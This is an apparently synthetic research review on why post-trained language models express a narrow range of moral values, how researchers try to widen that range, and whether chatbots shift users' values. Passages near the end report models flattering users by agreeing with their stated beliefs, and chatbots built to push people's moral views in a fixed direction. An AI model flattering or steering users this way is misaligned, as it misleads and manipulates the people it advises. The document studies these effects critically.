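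Winning rates give some indication of whether a model ranks values in a fixed order. If a model always applied the same order to the four headings that Chen and colleagues used, their global winning rates would be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If the winner depended on the circumstances, the rates would be closer to 0.5. But a model that chose at random would also score about 0.5. To tell careful judgment from random choice, researchers would need to repeat the questions and see whether the answers stayed the same.

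A ranking cannot show how evenly a model uses its values. Suppose people choose five values 13% of the time each and another five 7% of the time each, while a model chooses the first five 18% of the time each and the other five 2% of the time each. The two profiles have a correlation of 1, but the effective number of values, by the inverse Simpson index, is 9.2 for people and 6.1 for the model.

This may have happened in *Knowing But Not Doing*. People and models occupied separate regions on a map of their choices, which Huang, Qin and colleagues attribute mainly to the size of the scores rather than their order. Shares of choices add up to 100%, so models cannot choose every value more often than people do. If the difference is one of size, models must choose the popular values more often than people do and the unpopular ones less often. The researchers could test this by calculating effective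 numbers from their released data.

Rankings from forced choices are also a poor guide to what models write. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared such rankings with written arguments in small open models from five families. They estimated each model's preferences among 301 values from its choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They then asked the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they preferred most, and recorded how early each value appeared.

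The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated. Some of the mismatch may come from the methods, since the researchers inferred one set from wins and losses and the other from the order of arguments. Preferences also changed with the number of arguments, so the order of a model's priorities in a short answer did not reliably predict their order in a longer one. All the models had nine billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may be more consistent.

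## Why models narrow, and attempts to widen their range

Post-training turns a base model (a raw text predictor) into an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to write answers like those that human or machine judges preferred to an alternative. Many companies then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

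Russo and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so their study can't show which of these stages, if any, narrowed the models' range of values. Other researchers have looked for the cause by comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

### What post-training does to variety

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Over 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

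They measured such failures by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. They ran five tasks of this kind on OLMo-2, an open model with a published version from every training stage. The average distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimisation and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

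The base version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.20, a version trained on trillions more tokens without instructions scored 0.17, and the assistant version scored 0.54. This is good evidence that learning to be an assistant, rather than additional training in general, reduces variety, although the base models weren't reliable samplers either.

The amount of variety lost at each stage seems to depend on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two lines of assistants built from the same Olmo 3 base model. The first learned from the step-by-step reasoning of just two other models, and lost 62% of its variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning and only 4% more during preference optimisation. The second learned from a broader mix of sources, and lost 38% and 23% at the same stages. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety, while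 versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The two lines are not fully independent, because the second started from a fine-tuned version of the first.

The first line of models did not regain the lost variety when made to answer without reasoning beforehand. Raising the temperature also helps little. In some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, while the highest available setting was 2.

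### How far the loss concerns values

Choosing between A and B is very different from explaining a moral verdict, and some measures of variety mainly record differences in wording. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested base and assistant versions of a Qwen3 model on 200 factual questions, each asked ten times. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the assistant's into 3.6. But answers were grouped by the word pairs they shared, so a new phrasing of the same answer could count as a new group.

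When Olmo 3 models wrote stories, post-training increased the variety of words but reduced the variety of meaning, as measured by embeddings. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, variety of meaning fell by 78% in the line that had learned from two models. That line's answers to the same PRISM question still contradicted one another more than they agreed, but the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or incoherence. Embeddings also respond to topic and style, so the 78% fall does not mean that the model cited 78% fewer values.

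A few experiments examine values more directly. *Do LLMs Have Values?*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, mapped models' survey answers and compared the base and assistant versions of three models. The assistants' answers varied less and had different averages, although this does not show that fewer values influenced them. Nair and Wang asked models for ten sets of arguments about each everyday dilemma. After post-training, a model's arguments appealed to different values in a more consistent order across the sets.

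Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout post-training. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect on these stances, and the effect depended on the training data. Training a small Llama model on ChatGPT conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training it on synthetic instructions instead raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15 and hardly changed its probability of being neutral. Preference optimisation usually changed stances less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to preferred and rejected answers in the training data expressing nearly the same values. The study measured which side a model takes, which does not show how many values it mentions. A neutral answer may mention more values than a partisan one.

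This possibility is central to the main argument that post-training does little harm. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The base model mostly argued for one side, while the chat model mostly presented both, in answers about 11 times as long. The chat model's answers were more alike, but each covered much of the useful content scattered across several of the base model's answers. Lake and colleagues conclude that most of the lost variety was irrelevant or unhelpful text.

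Their argument explains why repeated answers can look alike without any loss of content, but it does not explain the Reddit result. Russo and colleagues counted every value mention in every rationale. If each model rationale had gathered many people's views, the mentions would have been spread widely, but 81.6% of them fell on ten values. The models also had to be concise, so they had little room to set out both sides.

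None of these experiments counted the values in moral rationales before and after post-training. Researchers could do so by giving the Moral Dilemma Dataset to every published stage of OLMo-2, with a few worked examples to help the base model answer in the right format.

### How preference data can narrow a model

One proposed cause is that judges prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and checked which of the two the raters found more helpful. The raters tended to favour the answer that a base model considered more probable. In simplified notation, their formula for the reward that an answer $y$ earns is

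$$R(y) = u(y) + \alpha \ln p(y) + \text{noise}$$

where $u(y)$ is the answer's real usefulness, $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for it and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Preference optimisation usually includes a penalty, $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. If several answers are equally useful, the ideal result of training is to raise each base probability to the power

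$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

and rescale the results to add up to 1. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, which has the same effect as permanently lowering the temperature to 0.5: three equally good reasons with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would move to 78%, 20% and 2%.

The evidence for the bias is only suggestive, because two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and a clearly written one may be both more probable and more helpful. The theory also leaves part of the narrowing unexplained, because much of the loss occurs in supervised fine-tuning, before any judge has compared two answers. Sharpening of this kind also cannot change which of two equally good reasons is more probable. In the Reddit study, well-being was far more prominent for the models than for people, so either the base models already favoured it or something else in training promoted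 it.

A second explanation is that the replies judges compare are often too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, judges cannot express a preference for a religious reply, and the model cannot learn that preference.

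To see how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models. They used two broad contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests. The researchers had prepared most of these replies to represent different values. The models wrote their own replies. Americans' choices were spread over all four combinations of values, while the models' English replies were almost always secular and self-expressive. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people chose from ready-made alternatives, while the models did not. It still shows that the usual candidate replies omit options that many people would choose.

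### How Dynamic Moral Profiling works

Russo and colleagues tried to widen the models' range with Dynamic Moral Profiling, a four-step prompting method that specifies how much weight the model should give each value. It requires no retraining.

1. The researchers count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human rationales. These overall frequencies are $G_0$.
2. For each topic $t$, they draw a set of weights $G_t$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1:

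$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0), \quad \alpha = 10$$

3. For each human judgment on a dilemma, they sample a profile from the weights for its topic. A profile might contain the three most prominent values in the sample, with scores that add up to 1.
4. They give the model the profile and the dilemma, and ask for a verdict and a rationale.

The constant $\alpha$ in the second step, the concentration parameter, is unrelated to the $\alpha$ for typicality bias. It controls how closely each topic follows the overall frequencies. Suppose that there are only three values, and that people cite autonomy 50% of the time, family 30% and honesty 20%. Multiplying by 10 gives the Dirichlet distribution the parameters 5, 3 and 2. One draw might be 62%, 21% and 17%, and another 38%, 45% and 17%. The average over many draws would be the original 50%, 30% and 20%. The standard deviation of a value's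 share $g$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{\alpha+1}}$$

which is 15 percentage points for autonomy. It would be 35 points if $\alpha$ were 1, and 7 points if $\alpha$ were 50.

In the fourth step, the prompt describes the model as an evaluator with a personal moral profile and includes the instruction, "Your moral judgment should be guided entirely by this profile." A profile for the tuition dilemma might give family a score of 0.5, autonomy 0.3 and honesty 0.2. The model answers about 32 times per dilemma, each time with a newly sampled profile, so the profiles represent the differences between commenters.

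Russo and colleagues do not fully explain the second step. They say that the weights reflect how often people cite each value on a given topic, but the published formula contains only the overall frequencies. As written, it would give each topic random weights, so parental responsibility might get the most weight in disputes between colleagues. Researchers usually fit such a model by adding the topic's own counts to the parameters. But the counts for a topic with thousands of mentions would far outweigh a constant of 10, so changing the constant would make little difference. In their tests, however, the average gap between the models' and people's verdicts was 18.2 points with a constant of 1, 8.0 with 10 and 14.2 with 50.

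### Results and how much of the gain is built in

The table compares the method with ordinary prompting, except for verdicts, where it compares the method with the council of models. The council was the best of the earlier approaches and had also outperformed demographic personas.

| Measure | Ordinary prompting | Dynamic Moral Profiling | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in verdicts, all dilemmas | 22 points | 8 points | |
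| Gap in verdicts, most contested dilemmas | 31 points | 5 points | |
| Share of mentions on the models' original top ten values | 81.6% | 51.3% | about 35% |
| Normalised entropy per dilemma | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Gap in verdicts, 300 unseen dilemmas | 24 points | 11 points | |
| Normalised entropy, 300 unseen dilemmas | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The method closed about two-thirds of the gap in the top-ten share and just over half the gap in entropy. Assuming Russo and colleagues divided the entropy by $\ln 60$, the effective number of values per dilemma rose from 6.6 to 8.4, compared with 10.3 for people. On the unseen dilemmas, it rose less, from 6.9 to 7.7, compared with 9.5.

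Part of this added diversity is to be expected. The researchers gave the models profiles listing values weighted by human frequencies, told them to rely on these, and then checked whether their rationales contained a more human mix of values. A model may mention punctuality, for example, because punctuality has a high score in its profile. The profiles also use the taxonomy's own labels, so when a model repeats a label, the extractor can easily find the value. More surprisingly, 51.3% of mentions still fell on the models' original ten values. That share would have been about a third if the rationales had closely followed the human frequencies.

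The better match in verdicts is less circular, because the profiles don't tell the model which verdict to give. A gap of 8 points is about the average difference between two random groups of 32 commenters, so by this measure the method does as well as asking a second group of that size. But some of the improvement could come from variety alone. On the most contested dilemmas, between 50% and 60% of commenters sided with the majority. A model that split its answers evenly on every such dilemma would miss by about 5 points on average, the same as Dynamic Moral Profiling, without using any information about the dilemma.

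The 5-point gap is also smaller than 32 independent answers should produce. Even if each answer were drawn with exactly the probabilities in the commenters' split, chance would leave an average gap of about 7 points. Averaging the answers over several runs might explain the smaller gap, since Russo and colleagues repeated their tests of the concentration parameter with ten random seeds.

They say they set the constant to 10 to allow moderate deviation from the overall frequencies. That value also gave the smallest gap of the five they tested, and if they knew this when they chose it, the main result would somewhat overstate the improvement. The gap still fell by more than half on the 300 unseen dilemmas, which are a fairer test. However, these dilemmas came from the same forum, where the human frequencies should fit well, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a community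 whose members cite different values.

Russo and colleagues also tried profiles built from six moral foundations instead of 60 values. These did no better than the earlier approaches. The researchers attribute this to the foundations being too general to guide a judgment. The result suggests that not every moral profile helps. A stricter control would keep the 60 values but shuffle the weights among them, so that punctuality might receive the weight of compassion. If shuffled profiles matched people's verdicts equally well, the human frequencies would not be responsible for the improvement. The control would also account for the new prompt no longer telling the model to be impartial.

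### Several perspectives in one answer

Most users see only one reply, so a method that varies the reasons across 32 replies does little for them. Russo and colleagues therefore made a second version that combines several profiles into a single rationale. They recruited 100 people, showed each person five dilemmas with both an ordinary and a combined rationale, and asked them to rate both rationales on seven-point scales.

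Participants rated the combined rationales 4.46 for reflecting multiple reasonable perspectives, compared with 4.11 for the ordinary ones, a statistically significant difference of 0.35 (p < 0.001). The differences in usefulness, clarity, acceptability and safety were 0.10 or less and not significant. People noticed the wider range, but the improvement was modest, and the combined rationales scored only a little above the middle of the scale. Russo and colleagues do not report how many values these rationales contained.

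Participants preferred the combined rationale in 51.6% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 48.4%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.032 for this difference, which is inconsistent with those percentages. With 500 comparisons, the split is 258 to 242, and a binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.5. A p-value of 0.032 would require about 274 choices for the combined rationale. The paper's main text cites a Wilcoxon test rather than a binomial one, but on 500 either-or choices the two give almost the same result. The study therefore provides no good evidence that people prefer either kind of rationale.

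### Asking for several answers

A simpler remedy is to ask the model for several different answers at once. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four separate replies from a model, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases, and at least one reflected survival values in 30%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. When they instead asked for all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

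This is the clearest evidence that a short prompt can widen the range of values models express. Some increase was to be expected from an instruction to be diverse, but unlike Dynamic Moral Profiling, this instruction does not list any values or how common they are. The models must already have been able to write traditional replies. However, the measure is coarse because it only records whether one of four replies leans towards a value, and the GPT-4o judge that classified the replies was right 80% to 91% of the time on examples with known labels.

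In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking a model for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They argue that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution produces something closer to the full range the base model learned. In creative writing, their method increased diversity of meaning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. They did not test it on moral values.

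Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses simple questions to compare the method with a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and the request with probabilities covered 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

Probabilities are more useful when the aim is to match how common each view is. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The distance from the real results averaged 0.46 when the model answered as 100 different personas, and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers in a single call. For moral dilemmas, a model could estimate how often people would cite each value, and software could use that estimate to choose which reasons to present. Comparing this method with Dynamic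 Moral Profiling would show how much the supplied human frequencies add to the model's own estimates.

### Combining and retraining models

Drawing answers from several models widens the range only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the same open-ended requests, then examined groups of the 50 most similar answers. If each model gave distinctive answers, all 50 in a group would tend to come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

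*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* disputes how much such similarities prove. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold because they answered the same request. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. But the paper also found that models can share a strong favourite. When 15 models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of their answers compared it to a river.

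The evidence on values also suggests that combining ordinary models achieves little. The council in the Reddit study matched people's verdicts only slightly better than its best member. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models learned people's differing preferences much better from varied replies by one model than from ordinary replies by 21 models. Specialised models may be more useful. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models trained on particular communities contribute perspectives and another model summarises them. The paper's own method trains a single small model to present several views, which avoids the need to run many models.

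Shifting some values may require changing the training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how easily they could shift the ten Schwartz values in two small models. Prompts were enough to shift six values in a Llama model and seven in a Qwen model. Shifting tradition required retraining in the Llama model, and even fine-tuning did not shift it enough to meet their threshold in the Qwen model.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, developed a post-training method intended to preserve variety. They collected more than 90 tasks, many with a range of acceptable answers, such as surveys and individual opinions. They fine-tuned base models on some and kept the rest for testing. Each training example contains several answers from the same source in random order, and the model learns to predict each one from those before it. Because the answers vary, it does best by spreading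 its probability over all the plausible ones.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues tested their training by asking models to predict individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, which was not in the training data. The base version of Gemma 3 picked the right answer 42.1% of the time, the standard assistant 40.4% and the new version 42.6%. The models differed far more in how much probability they gave to the answers people chose. If the published losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability was 22% for the base model, 2% for the assistant and 26% for the new version. The standard assistant's top answer was right almost as often as the other models', but it gave almost no probability to the remaining answers. The researchers have not tested whether their training also widens the range of values in written moral rationales.

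## Whether a narrow range is a fault, and what it does to users

Widening a model's range of values makes sense only if a wider range is better, and that depends partly on what the model is supposed to match. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- Overton pluralism means covering all the reasonable views in an answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
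- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective on request, such as that of a religion or a school of philosophy.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population gives it.

### One dilemma, three standards

Suppose 60% of people tell the writer of the tuition post to keep the money because it belongs to the writer, 30% say to keep it because the writer has children to provide for, and 10% say to pay because families support each other.

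A model that explains all three views in every reply has Overton pluralism. It lacks distributional pluralism, because hardly anyone in the population answers that way. Another model might give one view per reply, in the proportions 60, 30 and 10. It matches the population, but each user hears only one view, and for one user in ten that view is that they should pay. A third model might defend the writer's right to the money by default but argue well for family duty when a user requests it. It is steerable but lacks the other two kinds of pluralism.

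Russo and colleagues tested distributional pluralism, so models could still succeed by another standard. Lake and colleagues argue that post-training moves models from distributional towards Overton pluralism, which would make a model worse by the first standard and better by the second.

Steerability mainly helps users who already know which perspective they are missing. It is also limited, since *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that were both economically right-wing and liberal.

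Adapting to the user can also become flattery. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer of a crowd's views once a user had revealed their own belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent every view across all its answers and still agree with each user. For example, it might give the writer only reasons to keep the money and the brother only reasons why he deserves it.

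### Why breadth might matter

People tend to ask for advice when they can't settle a question themselves. In the Reddit study, the models matched people's verdicts best on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, which is where people need advice least. On a contested dilemma, a user who hears only about autonomy may never think of the consideration that would have changed their mind. Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation.

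The number of users makes this more serious. If millions of people never hear a particular consideration, their mistakes will not cancel out. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users.

Sorensen and colleagues also object to training a model on average preferences, because this treats disagreement between people as noise. When users fall into two opposed groups, an answer that suits the average user may suit neither group.

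### Why a model should not simply copy a crowd

A reason does not become better because many people give it. Some people might say that the brother deserves nothing because he was always their mother's favourite, and a model that copied people perfectly would give that reason as often as they do. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as the population voices it.

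It is also unclear which population a general chatbot should match. One Reddit forum does not represent people in general, and Sorensen and colleagues leave the question open for systems such as ChatGPT.

A third objection is that copying a crowd's range of views would make a model's advice unpredictable. Two people with the same problem would get different advice by chance, and neither could tell how the model usually weighs such cases. A consistent model is easier to check and correct.

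These are good objections to distributional pluralism, but they do not justify the models' narrow range. A model could be both broad and predictable by giving all the good reasons in every answer. The values that models express most often were also not chosen for their merit. Human raters' preference for familiar text may have contributed to the narrowing, and familiarity is no better a sign of merit than popularity.

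Overton pluralism is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Under the second condition, a view can still count as reasonable because it is popular. If the standard is too loose, a model will present weak views as equal to strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that models are bad at this.

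*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring two things together. If $H$ is the set of views that people support and $M$ is the set of views in the model's answer, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \quad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose people give five reasons about the tuition, and a model lists eight, including four of those five. Its coverage is 4/5, or 0.8, but its validity is only 4/8, or 0.5. A model can raise its coverage by making the list longer, so scoring by coverage alone rewards padding. This worry is realistic because *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a set of arguments contains.

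Even a complete and valid list of reasons can mislead if one reason gets ten sentences and each of the others gets half a sentence. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) addresses this by measuring both whether each topic appears and how prominent it is.

When Meta released Llama 4, it said the model should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and should not favour some views over others. This is closer to Overton pluralism than to copying the spread of views in a population. But presenting both sides is a low standard for moral advice, because it can leave out different reasons for the same view. The five replies about the brother in the opening example all took the same side, each for a different reason.

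### How many views one answer covers

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OvertonBench, the most detailed test of Overton pluralism so far. It has 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about personal values, such as "Should children look after parents in their old age?"

The researchers recruited 1,208 people, chosen to be representative of the United States, and gave each three questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

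After adjusting for question difficulty, each model covered between 35% and 42% of viewpoints on average. Together, the eight models covered 69%. A second score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.53.

These scores measure whether people feel represented, which is harder to achieve than mentioning their view. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints by this measure. The models may well have described several of these viewpoints, but too briefly or coolly to satisfy the people who held them. A perfect score may be impossible, because an answer that gives six groups equal space may not satisfy any of them. The published results include no answers written by people, so it is hard to say whether 40% is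 a poor score.

The number of viewpoints is also uncertain. About 60 people answered each question, and the software could treat one person as a group. On the question about gay conversion, the published scores imply that 11 of the 13 viewpoints belonged to one person each. The unweighted score penalises a model as much for missing one of these as for missing the majority view.

Both of Llama 4 Maverick's scores were slightly lower than those of the older Llama 3.3 on both sets of questions, although Meta had said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often. The differences are too small to show a decline, but they suggest that reducing a model's political lean does not automatically make it cover more views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage across only seven models, which is weak evidence of a trade-off.

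As a cheap way to test newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted people's ratings on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all the models. The reported rank correlation between the predicted and human results is 0.88, but it was calculated by replacing one model's human ratings at a time and keeping the rest. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26, or 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini overrated. The scores for the newer models are therefore rough.

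It would be fairer to judge models against how well people cover one another's views. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), Majer and colleagues did this for book reviews, comparing models' output with equally large samples of human reviews. Nobody appears to have done the same for moral advice.

### A conversation that shifted people's values for a while

Benchmarks like these measure what models write, and a narrow range matters more if it also affects users. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether an ordinary conversation with a model changes which values people put first.

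Two hundred American adults each received three real dilemmas from Reddit, one after another. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. After each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and answered 19 items from a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory.

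The groups differed only on the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, for five messages or up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend a decision. The instructions did not name any values. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the post.

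The main measure was personal focus. After subtracting each person's average rating, the researchers calculated

$$\frac{4\,\text{OC} + 3\,\text{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{CO} + 5\,\text{ST}}{10}$$

Here OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (mainly power and achievement), CO is conservation (such as tradition and security) and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). The numbers are counts of questionnaire items. A positive score means someone puts personal values ahead of social ones.

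All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, the three groups that had talked with a model moved to the personal side. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points on a six-point scale for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These effects were moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, while participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

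By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the groups that had used a model no longer differed significantly from the control group. About two-thirds of the drop in the difference came from those groups moving back. The rest came from the control group, whose personal focus kept rising for reasons the study does not explain.

The shift loosely matches Chen and colleagues' finding that models preferred growth to connection. But growth is closer to openness to change, whereas the participants moved mainly towards power and achievement. The study also cannot show that the models' own values caused the shift. Participants who talked with a model spent about four minutes longer on the task and had to respond actively, and no group discussed the dilemma with a person. Thinking harder about a young man whose stepfather wants to choose his career might make anyone value personal achievement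 more.

### Moving together without becoming alike

Rahman and colleagues did not detect any convergence on a common order of values. People can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, just as everyone in a room can take one step to the left without getting closer together. But with 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It could reliably detect convergence only if the spread of a group's value profiles shrank by about a quarter relative to the control group.

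By the third dilemma, people who had talked with a model differed less from one another than people in the control group did in how strongly they ranked some values above others. This was partly because the control group had become more varied.

The written advice did not become more alike across participants either. People reused words and ideas from their own conversations, and those conversations differed. Within each piece of advice, however, the ChatGPT group's sentences became closer in meaning, which suggests a narrower set of ideas. The results for Claude and Gemini were in the same direction but not statistically significant, and the effect had disappeared by the next dilemma. This is the study's closest measure of the range of users' reasons. Researchers could measure that range directly by extracting the values from all 600 pieces of advice.

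### Chatbots that argue for one side

Two other experiments found longer-lasting changes, but researchers had instructed the chatbots to push people in a particular direction. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and the other from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall well-being. Each of the 124 participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one version.

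In half of the dilemmas, the benefit of a harmful act would outweigh the harm, and in the other half it would not. Someone who rejects the act in both cases is relying on rules, while someone who accepts it only when the benefit is greater is weighing consequences. Participants moved towards the principle their chatbot had defended. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and 0.98 in how much they weighed consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

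A second experiment, with 274 people, asked about 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, which was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot also changed people's moral leanings, but the researchers found no significant indirect effect on their views of any policy. These estimates cover only the part of the conversations' effect that came through changes in moral leanings.

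In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still present two weeks later. Neutral conversations had no effect. The chatbot's arguments had small and inconsistent effects on how much punishment people wanted.

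The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so some of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out with additional analyses.

The studies used different follow-up questions, so these results do not show that persuasion lasts while the influence of a neutral conversation fades. In both persuasion experiments, participants were asked about the same cases again two weeks later, so they may have remembered arguments about them. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma. A fair comparison would use the same follow-up questions for both kinds of conversation.

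Lyu and colleagues built chatbots that each argued from a single principle, which makes them extreme examples of narrow advisers. Their effect is a reason to take narrowness seriously, but ordinary models mention several values and don't usually set out to persuade. None of the three experiments compared a narrow adviser with a broad one. To make that comparison, researchers could randomly assign people to receive advice with either two reasons or ten, keep the recommendation and length the same, and later ask them to explain their verdicts on new dilemmas. If people given two reasons then cited fewer values than people given ten, a model's narrow range would be narrowing its users' range too.
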